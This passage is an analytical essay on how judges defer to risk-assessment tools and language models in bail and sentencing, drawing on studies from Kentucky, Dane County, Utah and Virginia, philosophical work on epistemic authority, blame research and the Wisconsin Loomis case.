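In philosophy, an epistemic authority is a source whose word is better evidence than one's own judgment. The strictest account of how to treat one comes from Linda Zagzebski, who extended Joseph Raz's argument about political authority to belief, as Wright notes in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016). Raz gave the example of two people who take a dispute to arbitration. They accept that the ruling replaces the reasons each had for their own side, because arbitration would be pointless if they kept acting on those reasons.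 On Zagzebski's view, as Jäger summarises it in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt the belief and replace all their earlier reasons with the fact that the authority holds it. This is known as pre-emption.

The main argument for pre-emption appeals to track records. If a tool is right about 80 defendants in 100 and a judge about 70, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 38 defendants, and the tool will be right about 24 of them. A judge who always defers gets 80 right, while one who overrides the tool at random in half of the disagreements gets 75. Deferring only some of the time therefore makes decisions less accurate, unless the judge has some way of telling when the tool is wrong. A judge who spotted ten of the tool's 14 mistakes in those disagreements, and wrongly overrode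 it only four times, would get 86 right. For yes-or-no predictions, overriding helps if the judge is right in more than half of the overrides.

Defenders of the rival "total evidence" view count on people being able to do this. For them an authority's word is a weighty piece of evidence that joins a person's own reasons instead of replacing them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the view to software. Users should defer to a system with a proven advantage, except in four situations:

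- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- An equally reliable source disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account.

These exceptions fit the court cases well. OxRec's developers built it using data on Swedish prisoners, but Dutch staff used it on suspects awaiting judgment. Lamonte Mims's score left out his three months in jail. But somebody has to notice that an exception applies. No judge could have known that the Dutch software had swapped its formulas, and a judge following Lange's rule would have deferred to it in good faith. Outside the four exceptions the user defers, which puts Lange closer to Zagzebski in practice than the name of the view suggests.

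Philosophers also disagree about whether software can be an epistemic authority. Lange thinks it can, because authority requires being reliable and better placed to know, not having beliefs, although few current systems meet that standard. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are, and rejects the idea that people must therefore rely on them. The label matters little to a judge, since a doctor trusts a thermometer over a hand on the forehead without considering it an expert. But a tool with an AUC of 0.65 is much less reliable than a thermometer, and a judge, unlike a doctor taking a temperature, may have to justify the tool's result to a party's lawyer.

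### The comparison with expert witnesses

Judges have always relied on people who know more than they do. A judge who accepts DNA evidence could not repeat the laboratory work, but the ruling is still considered the judge's own. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, defends this kind of reliance in general. A child who avoids a hot stove only because a parent said to is as safe from burns as a child who understands heat. Similarly, one court may treat another's conclusion as settled without examining the reasoning, sometimes because it doubts its own expertise.

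A judge who defers to an expert can still explain why that source deserves trust, by saying who the expert is, how the method works, and how the evidence held up under questioning. A judge could do the same for a risk tool by citing a local validation study and confirming that the entries on the form are correct.

The comparison weakens at three points, though. First, Ferreira concedes that people can, at least in principle, discuss their reasoning, while the most complex algorithms cannot. (A defence lawyer can, however, check the PSA's sum.) Second, a reason for trusting a source can be unsound without anyone in court being able to tell. A Dutch judge in 2020 could have written that Oxford researchers had tested OxRec on Dutch cases, which was true but irrelevant to the faulty software. Third, an expert usually speaks to one issue among several, whereas the prediction in a bail hearing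 is most of what the judge has to decide, so deferring on it comes much closer to handing over the ruling.

Another objection is that judges' own reasons reveal less than the argument assumes. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, points out that critics of machines want an explanation that matches how the decision was really made, and that honest judges often fail to give one. Judges can be unsure what they ought to do, and their rulings may not show how they dealt with that doubt. Suppose a judge thinks the law probably permits detention, but considers wrongful detention far worse than wrongful release. The judge might reasonably release the defendant and then write as if the law clearly required it.

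Tamez and Symons note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that courts already tolerate decisions whose reasoning is hidden. Juries deliberate in secret, and judges do not explain every ruling. But people can still say who made those decisions. Answerability in court seems to require a person who stands behind stated reasons that the parties can challenge and a higher court can review, rather than a full record of the judge's thinking. A judge can meet that standard while relying on a tool to predict risk, provided the judge discloses this in the ruling and explains why the predicted risk justifies detention.

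### What the judge notices

A judge can weigh a score against other evidence only if the judge still notices that evidence, which several writers in 2026 doubt. According to Mr. Online's *Onderzoekers waarschuwen* (2026) ("Researchers warn"), Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks of the University of Amsterdam warn that AI may affect what judges see in a case and consider important, as well as what they decide. They call this danger a loss of the "judicial gaze". Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, makes a related argument from the philosopher Iris Murdoch's view that seeing a situation properly is itself a moral achievement. She fears that automated adjudication would disrupt the law's ability to help people see better over time. Schwartz (2026), writing as a judge in *The art of judging in the era of AI*, worries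 about "discretion flattening", in which persuasive AI analysis narrows the room for independent judgment.

A judge who begins with two low scores may treat a fact such as Hercules Shepherd's likely expulsion from school as background, and a judge who begins with a summary written by software may never read that fact if the summary leaves it out.

This would weaken the total evidence view more than the pre-emption view. A judge who tries to combine the score with an independent reading of the file may count the score twice, because it has already shaped that reading. The argument is conceptual so far, and van Grunsven acknowledges that approaches to law centred on perception are a minority position. But it can be tested: if it is right, judges who see the advice first will mention different facts from judges who see it last.

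### Language models against federal judges

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can apply the law and write the ruling, whereas risk tools only make predictions. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested language models on cases that federal judges had decided in earlier experiments.

In the first comparison, Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal modelled on a real war crimes conviction. Other researchers had already put the case to 31 federal judges and 91 law students. In each version, the precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. When the precedent favoured upholding the remorseful man's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, the students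 in about 91% of cases and the judges in about 40%. Overall, sympathy swayed the judges, though none mentioned it in their written reasons.

That last finding is a problem for the view that human reasons guarantee answerability. However, the experiment involved few judges, the precedent did not bind them, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents. Remorse might also have been legally relevant to the defendant's intent.

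The later experiment used a more ordinary dispute. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and the court had set her damages for pain and similar harm at $750,000. Kansas law would cap them at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the legally correct choice in all 200 runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also chose correctly every time. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time.

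The judges systematically applied the cap less often than the law required, in 31% of cases rather than 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points where the law was a fixed rule and 17 where it was a flexible standard. Posner and Saran suggest that judges were trying to spare a badly injured woman an arbitrary limit, and did so more freely where the law gave them more discretion. They are also unsure that the flexible standard had only one correct answer. If it did not, the 52% figure counts some legitimate judgments as errors. Still, a judge who avoids the cap because it seems unjust, but writes only about where the parties lived, has not taken responsibility for that choice.

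A model that follows the law closely can still be swayed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups on the same facts, with opposing arguments written by other models of varying ability. The quality of the argument could sway every major model tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. Human judges can be swayed too, but if many courts used the same model, lawyers could rehearse against it until they found arguments that worked, then use them in all of those courts. Results also vary with the task. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that when Duke University researchers compared chatbots with people on what a "reasonable person" would think or do, the chatbots did well in some areas and showed worrying patterns in others.

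Better performance strengthens the case for deferring to AI on settled points of law. The objection that machines give no reasons still applies to risk scores, but language models do give reasons, and often good ones. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors compared answers to contract law questions without knowing who had written them, and they preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). The study used teaching questions, not court cases, but its results make it hard to argue that machines cannot explain a legal conclusion.

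Even a well-reasoned draft is a concern if the judge signs it without examining it. A judge who signs because the model is usually right relies only on its track record, which will not appear in the ruling. If the judge instead checks the draft against the case file and agrees with it, its reasons become the judge's own, much as they do with a clerk's draft.

### Whether people are owed a human decision

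In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that defendants would lose something if a model decided their cases, even if it were more accurate than any judge and wrote better rulings. She thinks a person facing life in prison deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and regards it as a form of respect that judges owe because of their role. Her concern applies even when the machine is right, so it is about more than having somebody to blame for mistakes. She also thinks judges who hand over such decisions diminish themselves by giving up the capacity to take responsibility.

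The usual reply is that people have a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Winter even suggests that there may be an obligation to adopt AI if it outperforms judges. The reply has force in bail cases, where someone who spends three months in jail because of a bad prediction gains little from knowing that a conscientious person made it.

Cox finds this reply incomplete too, because it assumes that somebody knows what "better" means. A machine's designers usually have to fix its objective in advance, while a judge can remain unsure about the right objective and consider the stakes of each case. In the New York simulations, for example, the algorithm could reduce crime or the number of people in jail, but its accuracy did not determine which goal to prefer.

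Susienka's argument is therefore strongest where a decision depends on values, as in sentencing, and weakest where it depends on a forecast that a tool makes better than a judge does. It does not give a judge grounds for ignoring a good prediction. A judge who merely signs the decision or reads out the recommended level of supervision does not satisfy the argument, even if the recommendation is correct. Judge Jackson's remark to Shepherd came close to satisfying it.

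## Measuring whether the advice changes decisions and whether blame moves with it

The San Francisco judges and the Dutch probation officers mostly agreed with their tools, but agreement doesn't show how much the advice influenced them. To measure that, researchers have to compare decisions made with the advice to similar decisions made without it. Studies that did this in several American states found a large effect in Kentucky but small or mixed effects in the others.

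A judge may follow a recommendation because it is probably right, or because the decision will be easier to defend if the defendant reoffends. In the second case, even if the judge learns nothing about the defendant from the tool, it can change decisions just by changing who the judge thinks will be held responsible for a mistake.

### A new recommendation in Kentucky

The best evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which compared bail decisions before and after a change in Kentucky law.

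Kentucky judges set bail by telephone at the time. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer employed by the court described the arrest and the defendant to a judge, who decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer had filled in a checklist of twelve questions. The Minneapolis Fed lists the points for each, such as seven for a new offence while another case was pending, three for an earlier conviction for escape and two for having no verified local address. A total of 0–5 points meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high, and judges could hear the level but not the number of points.

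On June 8, 2011, a law took effect that recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change the checklist. Judges could still require money if they gave the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

In most courts, judges receive the prediction and the recommendation together, so nobody can tell which changed their minds. In Kentucky, judges already had access to the prediction when a law added the recommendation. If recommendations work only by informing people, adding one should not have changed the judges' decisions, because a judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

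The legislature's cut-off was a policy choice. Before the law, judges let 32% of defendants go without money bail. The new rule recommended this in 90% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, while the legislature chose scores below 14. It could also have chosen scores below 2, in effect advising judges to be stricter than before. All three cut-offs could be used with the same checklist and the same predictions. The people who built the checklist therefore had little to do with how many defendants the advice favoured, which was its most important feature.

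### How large the effect was

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She left out many minor offences because the same law required police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which could have changed the mix of people in jail.

Her first method, a difference-in-differences design, compares the change for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and their trends showed no sign of diverging in the months before June 2011. The share of lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by 15 percentage points from 31% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about half. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

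The second method compares only defendants near the cut-off. Those who scored 13 posed almost the same risk as those who scored 14, but only a score of 13 came with a recommendation for leniency. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision. Part of this gap predated the law: it was already 6.5 percentage points before June 2011, because a score of 14 also carried the label "high risk" and more of the people just above the cut-off had felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves an effect of about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, a rise of roughly 40% over the 16% lenient rate among people who scored 14.

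The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Any judges who had never asked for it would have started receiving the prediction and the recommendation on the same day, making their effects hard to separate. To estimate how common this was, Albright compared how judges treated people on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation alone between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions for people near the cut-off. The Minneapolis Fed's article gives 50%, based on an earlier version of the study.

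The 80% is a rough estimate because there were less than three months of data from before the law, and the calculation assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both boundaries. A second check, which doesn't need that assumption, uses the roughly 7% of cases that involved a misdemeanor charge and a defendant with no points. Judges could easily see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. New information is unlikely to explain that increase.

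Albright cites a 2012 study of arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines, in which Shawn Bushway and colleagues also found that mistakenly high or low recommendations still affected sentences. Miscounting Lamonte Mims's days in jail led to a mistake of this kind.

### What a mistake costs the judge

To explain why a recommendation might work without adding information, Albright models a judge who wants to avoid criticism. The judge can choose money bail or no money bail. With money bail, some defendants cannot pay and stay in jail, and the judge bears some cost for that. If a defendant does pay and then reoffends, the judge has at least been seen to be strict, so the model sets that cost at zero. Without money bail, a defendant who reoffends or misses court makes the decision look like a mistake, and the judge bears a much larger cost. Comparing the two options gives a rule. The judge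 sets money bail when

P(misconduct) > P(detention) × cost of detention ÷ cost of a visible mistake

P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant reoffends or misses court if released without money bail, and P(detention) is the chance that a defendant who gets money bail stays in jail.

In an invented example, half of the people who get money bail stay in jail, a detention brings the judge 1 unit of criticism, and a visible mistake brings 5. The threshold is then 0.5 × 1 ÷ 5, or 10%, so a defendant with a 15% risk gets money bail. Now a law recommends release, and the judge expects half as much criticism for a mistake that followed the recommendation. The criticism for a mistake falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 20%, so the same defendant goes home without paying.

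The judge in this example has the same view of the defendant as before, but now expects the legislature to take some of the blame. This is diffusion of responsibility, but it isn't obviously bad. Since only mistaken releases come to light, a judge who worries about criticism will detain too many people. A recommendation that reduces that worry could bring the decision closer to what the judge thinks is right.

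Conversely, a recommendation to detain would make release riskier for the judge, because a judge who released someone by mistake would also have gone against the advice. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal over the low bail of a person who went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. She also cites research on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose release rate halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so that case is weaker evidence than the Kentucky one.

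### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review doesn't cover Albright's study, are much more cautious. They think risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In one laboratory experiment they describe, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. A 2019 analysis that pooled 22 field studies found that somewhat fewer people were incarcerated after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

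The review gives most weight to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases as they came in, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA's result (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 hearings.

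Without the PSA, the judge's decision matched what the tool would have recommended in 70% of hearings. With it, the rate rose to 75.5%, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The 5.6-point difference has a standard error of 2 points, which makes it hard to attribute to chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% as the rate at which judges followed the PSA when they had it, but the trial's table gives that as the rate without it.

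A second trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests. Judges saw the charges, the officer's statement and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. For randomly selected defendants, they also saw the PSA and its recommendation.

The case counts and percentages in the two papers show how often judges required cash bail, depending on what the tool recommended:

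| | Cash bail without the PSA | Cash bail with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County, tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah, tool recommended release | 80% | 72% |
| Utah, tool did not recommend release | 85% | 84% |

In Dane County, the PSA's advice made the judge more lenient with people it favoured and stricter with the others. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of hearings with or without the PSA. Comparing only the totals would hide the tool's effect.

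In Utah, the tool's recommendations for release clearly influenced judges, though judges still rejected most of them. Among people whom the tool recommended for release, the share released rose from 20% to 28%. That is a relative increase of about 40%, as large as the effect in Kentucky. But judges who saw the recommendation still rejected it in 72% of those cases.

Unlike Kentucky's figures, Utah's do not isolate the effect of the recommendation. The PSA printout also listed the defendant's criminal history, so a judge who had not looked it up might have been reacting to a clean record rather than to the recommendation. Imai and colleagues also warn against using such simple comparisons to decide whether judges made better decisions.

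In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and releasing someone who then got into trouble. The judge's error rate was about the same with the PSA as without it. This is the "null result" in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review. It concerns accuracy, so the advice may still have changed decisions.

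### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, according to *Judging Risk*, and its experience also covers a longer period. From the early 2000s, the guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for nonviolent offenders with low scores and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just above and just below the cut-offs.

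Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who scored just high enough for the longer sentencing range were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those who scored just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. In both comparisons, the people on either side of the cutoff were nearly identical on paper.

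However, the overall use of prison and jail for nonviolent offenders did not change. Courts gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges gave alternative sentences to fewer than half of the people recommended for them, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 15 points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), adds that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Judges who overrode the tool for a 19-year-old were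 probably treating youth as a reason for mercy, as they are legally expected to do and the score does not, rather than misjudging risk.

### Why the large and small effects are compatible

Albright's result and the review's conclusion conflict less than they seem to. After the Kentucky law, lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 31% to about 46%, so judges still required money in more than half of the cases where the legislature had recommended against it. That rate of overriding the advice would be consistent with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review.

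The effect of advice also depends on how far it departs from existing practice. When recommendations mostly match what judges already do, even a judge who always follows them will change few decisions. Kentucky's legislature asked for far more leniency than judges had been granting, so there was much room for change, whereas the judge in Dane County already agreed with the tool in most hearings.

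Some studies also measure what happened after the judge's decision. Albright measures whether the judge asked for money in the first bail decision, but many defendants who get money bail pay it and go home, so an increase in lenient decisions can produce a much smaller increase in releases. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, writes that a pretrial tool in Kentucky did not increase releases overall because judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports on a study by the Data Collaborative for Justice which found that judges in New York City also depart from their release recommendations and are not consistent across races.

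For assigning responsibility, the effect near the cut-off matters more than the average. A tool that changes one decision in fifteen has a modest effect on a court system, but it may be the reason a particular person is in jail. These methods can show that some decisions changed, but not which ones. In Dane County, the judge required cash bail from 173 people for whom the tool had recommended it. According to the trial's own comparison, most of them would have had to pay anyway, but nobody can identify those who would not.

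### What judges say about the scores

Interviews help explain the overrides, and show that judges made some of them without weighing the advice. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. Most of the judges ignored it, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". Some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it, and one did not know how the result would arrive.

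Most of these judges wanted more data at sentencing, and even enthusiasts for risk assessment dismissed this tool, so distrust of algorithms was not the main reason they rejected it. After years of public hearings, opponents had persuaded the state's sentencing commission to stop showing judges the risk scores. The tool now only marked low-risk and high-risk defendants as people on whom the judge should order "additional information", usually a report that could take 60 days. In many counties the report contained little that a judge could not learn by asking the defendant. The legislature had required a risk tool in 2010. After nearly a decade of work, the state had one that satisfied the law but, according to the commission's own early analysis, had no effect on sentences.

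Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically. According to a news summary, techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), some judges thought the tools gave too little weight to long juvenile records or certain gun charges, and many let their moral views about particular charges decide when a score counted. Others used the scores to save time in hearings that often last less than five minutes.

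A judge who cites the score when it supports a decision and dismisses it when it doesn't still controls the outcome, but the ruling may make the tool seem more influential than it was. This is the opposite of automation bias and just as bad for answerability, because the parties will argue about the score while the judge's real reason, perhaps a strong view about gun charges, goes unchallenged.

An override also doesn't prove that a judge has thought carefully. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of reoffending or missing court. Both groups were exercising discretion, so counting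 overrides would not distinguish them.

Some judges may not know enough about a tool to do either well. In a survey of Virginia judges, 29% said they were "very familiar" with the risk tool they used, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018).

### Whether fear of blame explains the results

Albright calls her findings "consistent with" the idea that recommendations make mistakes less damaging to judges. Her caution is warranted because other motives would produce the same numbers. A judge may follow the recommendation out of respect for the legislature's right to set bail policy. Judges may also want to avoid extra effort. After the law, a judge who wanted money bail had to give a reason, and even a small extra step can change a decision that takes a few minutes.

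Habit is another possibility. Before the law, judges required money bail from about a third of the misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors. Fear of a scandal doesn't obviously explain this, since these defendants were the least likely to embarrass anyone. Perhaps money bail was simply routine for certain charges, and the recommendation prompted judges to reconsider.

The court records can't settle this, because they don't include what officers and judges said on the phone. A more direct test would compare judges who differ in how much they have to fear from blame. If judges are trying to avoid blame, the recommendation should have a larger effect on those who face an election soon, and in cases that newspapers are likely to cover. If they follow it out of respect for the legislature, the effect should be about the same across judges and cases.

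Evidence from Virginia offers some support for the blame explanation. The scores for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average after the change. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on release featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential campaign. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Alternatively, the scores may have convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation less satisfying because the tool only ranked offenders and gave no rates of reoffending.

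Even this testimony is about judges' situation in general. A judge who says that wrongful releases are dangerous for a career has not said that this danger decided any particular case, and few judges would admit that it had. They may not know whether it did, because a score that agrees with a decision can make it feel both safer and better founded, and judges would need unusual self-knowledge to tell which feeling influenced them.

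### Whether the public blames the judge less

Even if judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame, doing so may not work. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with a story about a repeat drunk driver. In every version, a judge gives the man probation instead of prison, and he later causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian.

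In one version, the judge received no advice. In others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both recommended either probation or prison, so the judge had either followed or rejected the advice. Each participant read one version and rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers used two samples chosen to represent the US population, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks and one of 1,842. They had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame and rejecting it would increase blame.

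The first prediction failed. Participants blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9% of the scale, or about 0.8 of a point. Rejecting the algorithm increased blame by about 6%, which was not significantly different from the increase for following it. Whether the advice came from software or a probation officer also made no significant difference. When the algorithm had recommended probation, participants blamed it too, but they did not blame the judge any less.

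Ozer and colleagues then ran a third survey with about 1,400 people, in which blame for the judge did not differ significantly between the versions. The small increase in the first two samples may therefore be due to chance, and the surveys do not establish that using an algorithm makes judges look worse. But all three samples are evidence against the idea that it protects them from blame.

In the third survey, people who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who said this blamed the judge more. In the comments, some respondents pointed out that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this part of the analysis, which was not very robust. When the judge had rejected the algorithm, the people who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those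 who trusted them least.

In these surveys, adding an algorithm gave respondents another target for blame, and they did not just divide a fixed amount of blame among more targets. This fits the reaction of Edward French's sister, who blamed the judge for following the recommendation.

The surveys don't rule out Albright's explanation. Judges could be acting on mistaken beliefs about the public. They may also worry less about the average citizen than about a reporter, an election opponent or a higher court, any of whom might accept a recommendation as a good excuse. The participants read only a few sentences about an imaginary judge, but in a real case they would hear the judge's defenders point to the score, and perhaps a legislator defend the policy. The story also covers only a wrongful release, and a wrongful detention would be hard to test in the same way.

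Judges who wrongly believe that others will share the blame would make decisions they would otherwise avoid, then find after a death that they carry all of it. They might respond by returning to their old habits. The declining use of risk scores in Virginia is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's suggestion that judges did not find the scores useful.

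### The moral crumple zone

Such a judge is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with only limited control over a complex system takes the blame for its failure, and the system's reputation survives. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed errors by the operators, who had been led by a control-room light to think that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

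Ozer and colleagues' results partly support this idea. Participants blamed the judge, the nearest human, just as much when an algorithm had recommended the decision. But they also blamed the algorithm, so the judge did not shield it completely. The story did not mention a developer, a court administrator or a legislature, so we don't know how participants would have divided the blame among them. News reports about a crime usually name the judge and may never mention the office that filled in the form.

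A judge, unlike a plant operator, also has full legal power to reject the advice and a duty to consider doing so. Blaming a judge for following a bad recommendation is therefore not always unfair. Utah's judges rejected most of the recommendations for release, so they had a real choice. The description fits better when the person who acted on the advice could not see the fault, as with OxRec's swapped formulas. If someone had committed a serious crime after a report that put the risk too low, the public would probably have blamed the officer who signed the report and the judge who read it before blaming the programmers.

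## Designing oversight so that the judge really decides

It is fair to blame a judge for following bad advice only if the judge had a real chance to reject it. Besides the legal power to reject the advice, the judge needs information about the tool and the case, the competence to use that information, enough time, and no penalty for saying no. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who oversee AI, lists similar requirements: knowledge, causal power, attention and motivation. It warns that overseers who lack these may rubber-stamp the output and still bear the responsibility.

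A court can follow every formal rule and still leave people without what they need to question a risk score. Dutch probation officers had full authority to depart from the risk tool OxRec but could not see its weights. More than a fifth of the Virginia judges in one survey knew little about their own risk tool. Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation with a few words by telephone, but had only minutes to find a reason for doing so. A judge who is free to reject a score may have no other basis for a decision if the only account of the defendant's record is a summary by the same software. Elected judges face no formal penalty for releasing someone with a high score, but a newspaper or an election opponent may attack them for it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm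 but not the means.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known attempt by a court to keep judges in charge of a risk score came in the case of Eric Loomis. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged him with five crimes, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS risk assessment, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

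The report also warned against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

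Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process. He said he could not check its accuracy because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him and took his sex into account. An expert witness added that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge answered that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

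The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It rejected the objection about secrecy, reasoning that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answers. That protects defendants against errors like the miscount of Lamonte Mims's days in jail, but not against an error in the formula. OxRec's software could produce a wrong result from thirteen correct answers. On the other two points, the court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that a sentence remains individual as long as a group-based score does not decide it.

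The court therefore set limits. A judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry five written warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
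- The scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed the tool for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

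Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and had received few answers. She also thought her colleagues were mistaken to refuse a brief from Northpointe. She wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would be hard, since the state's highest court had struggled to understand it.

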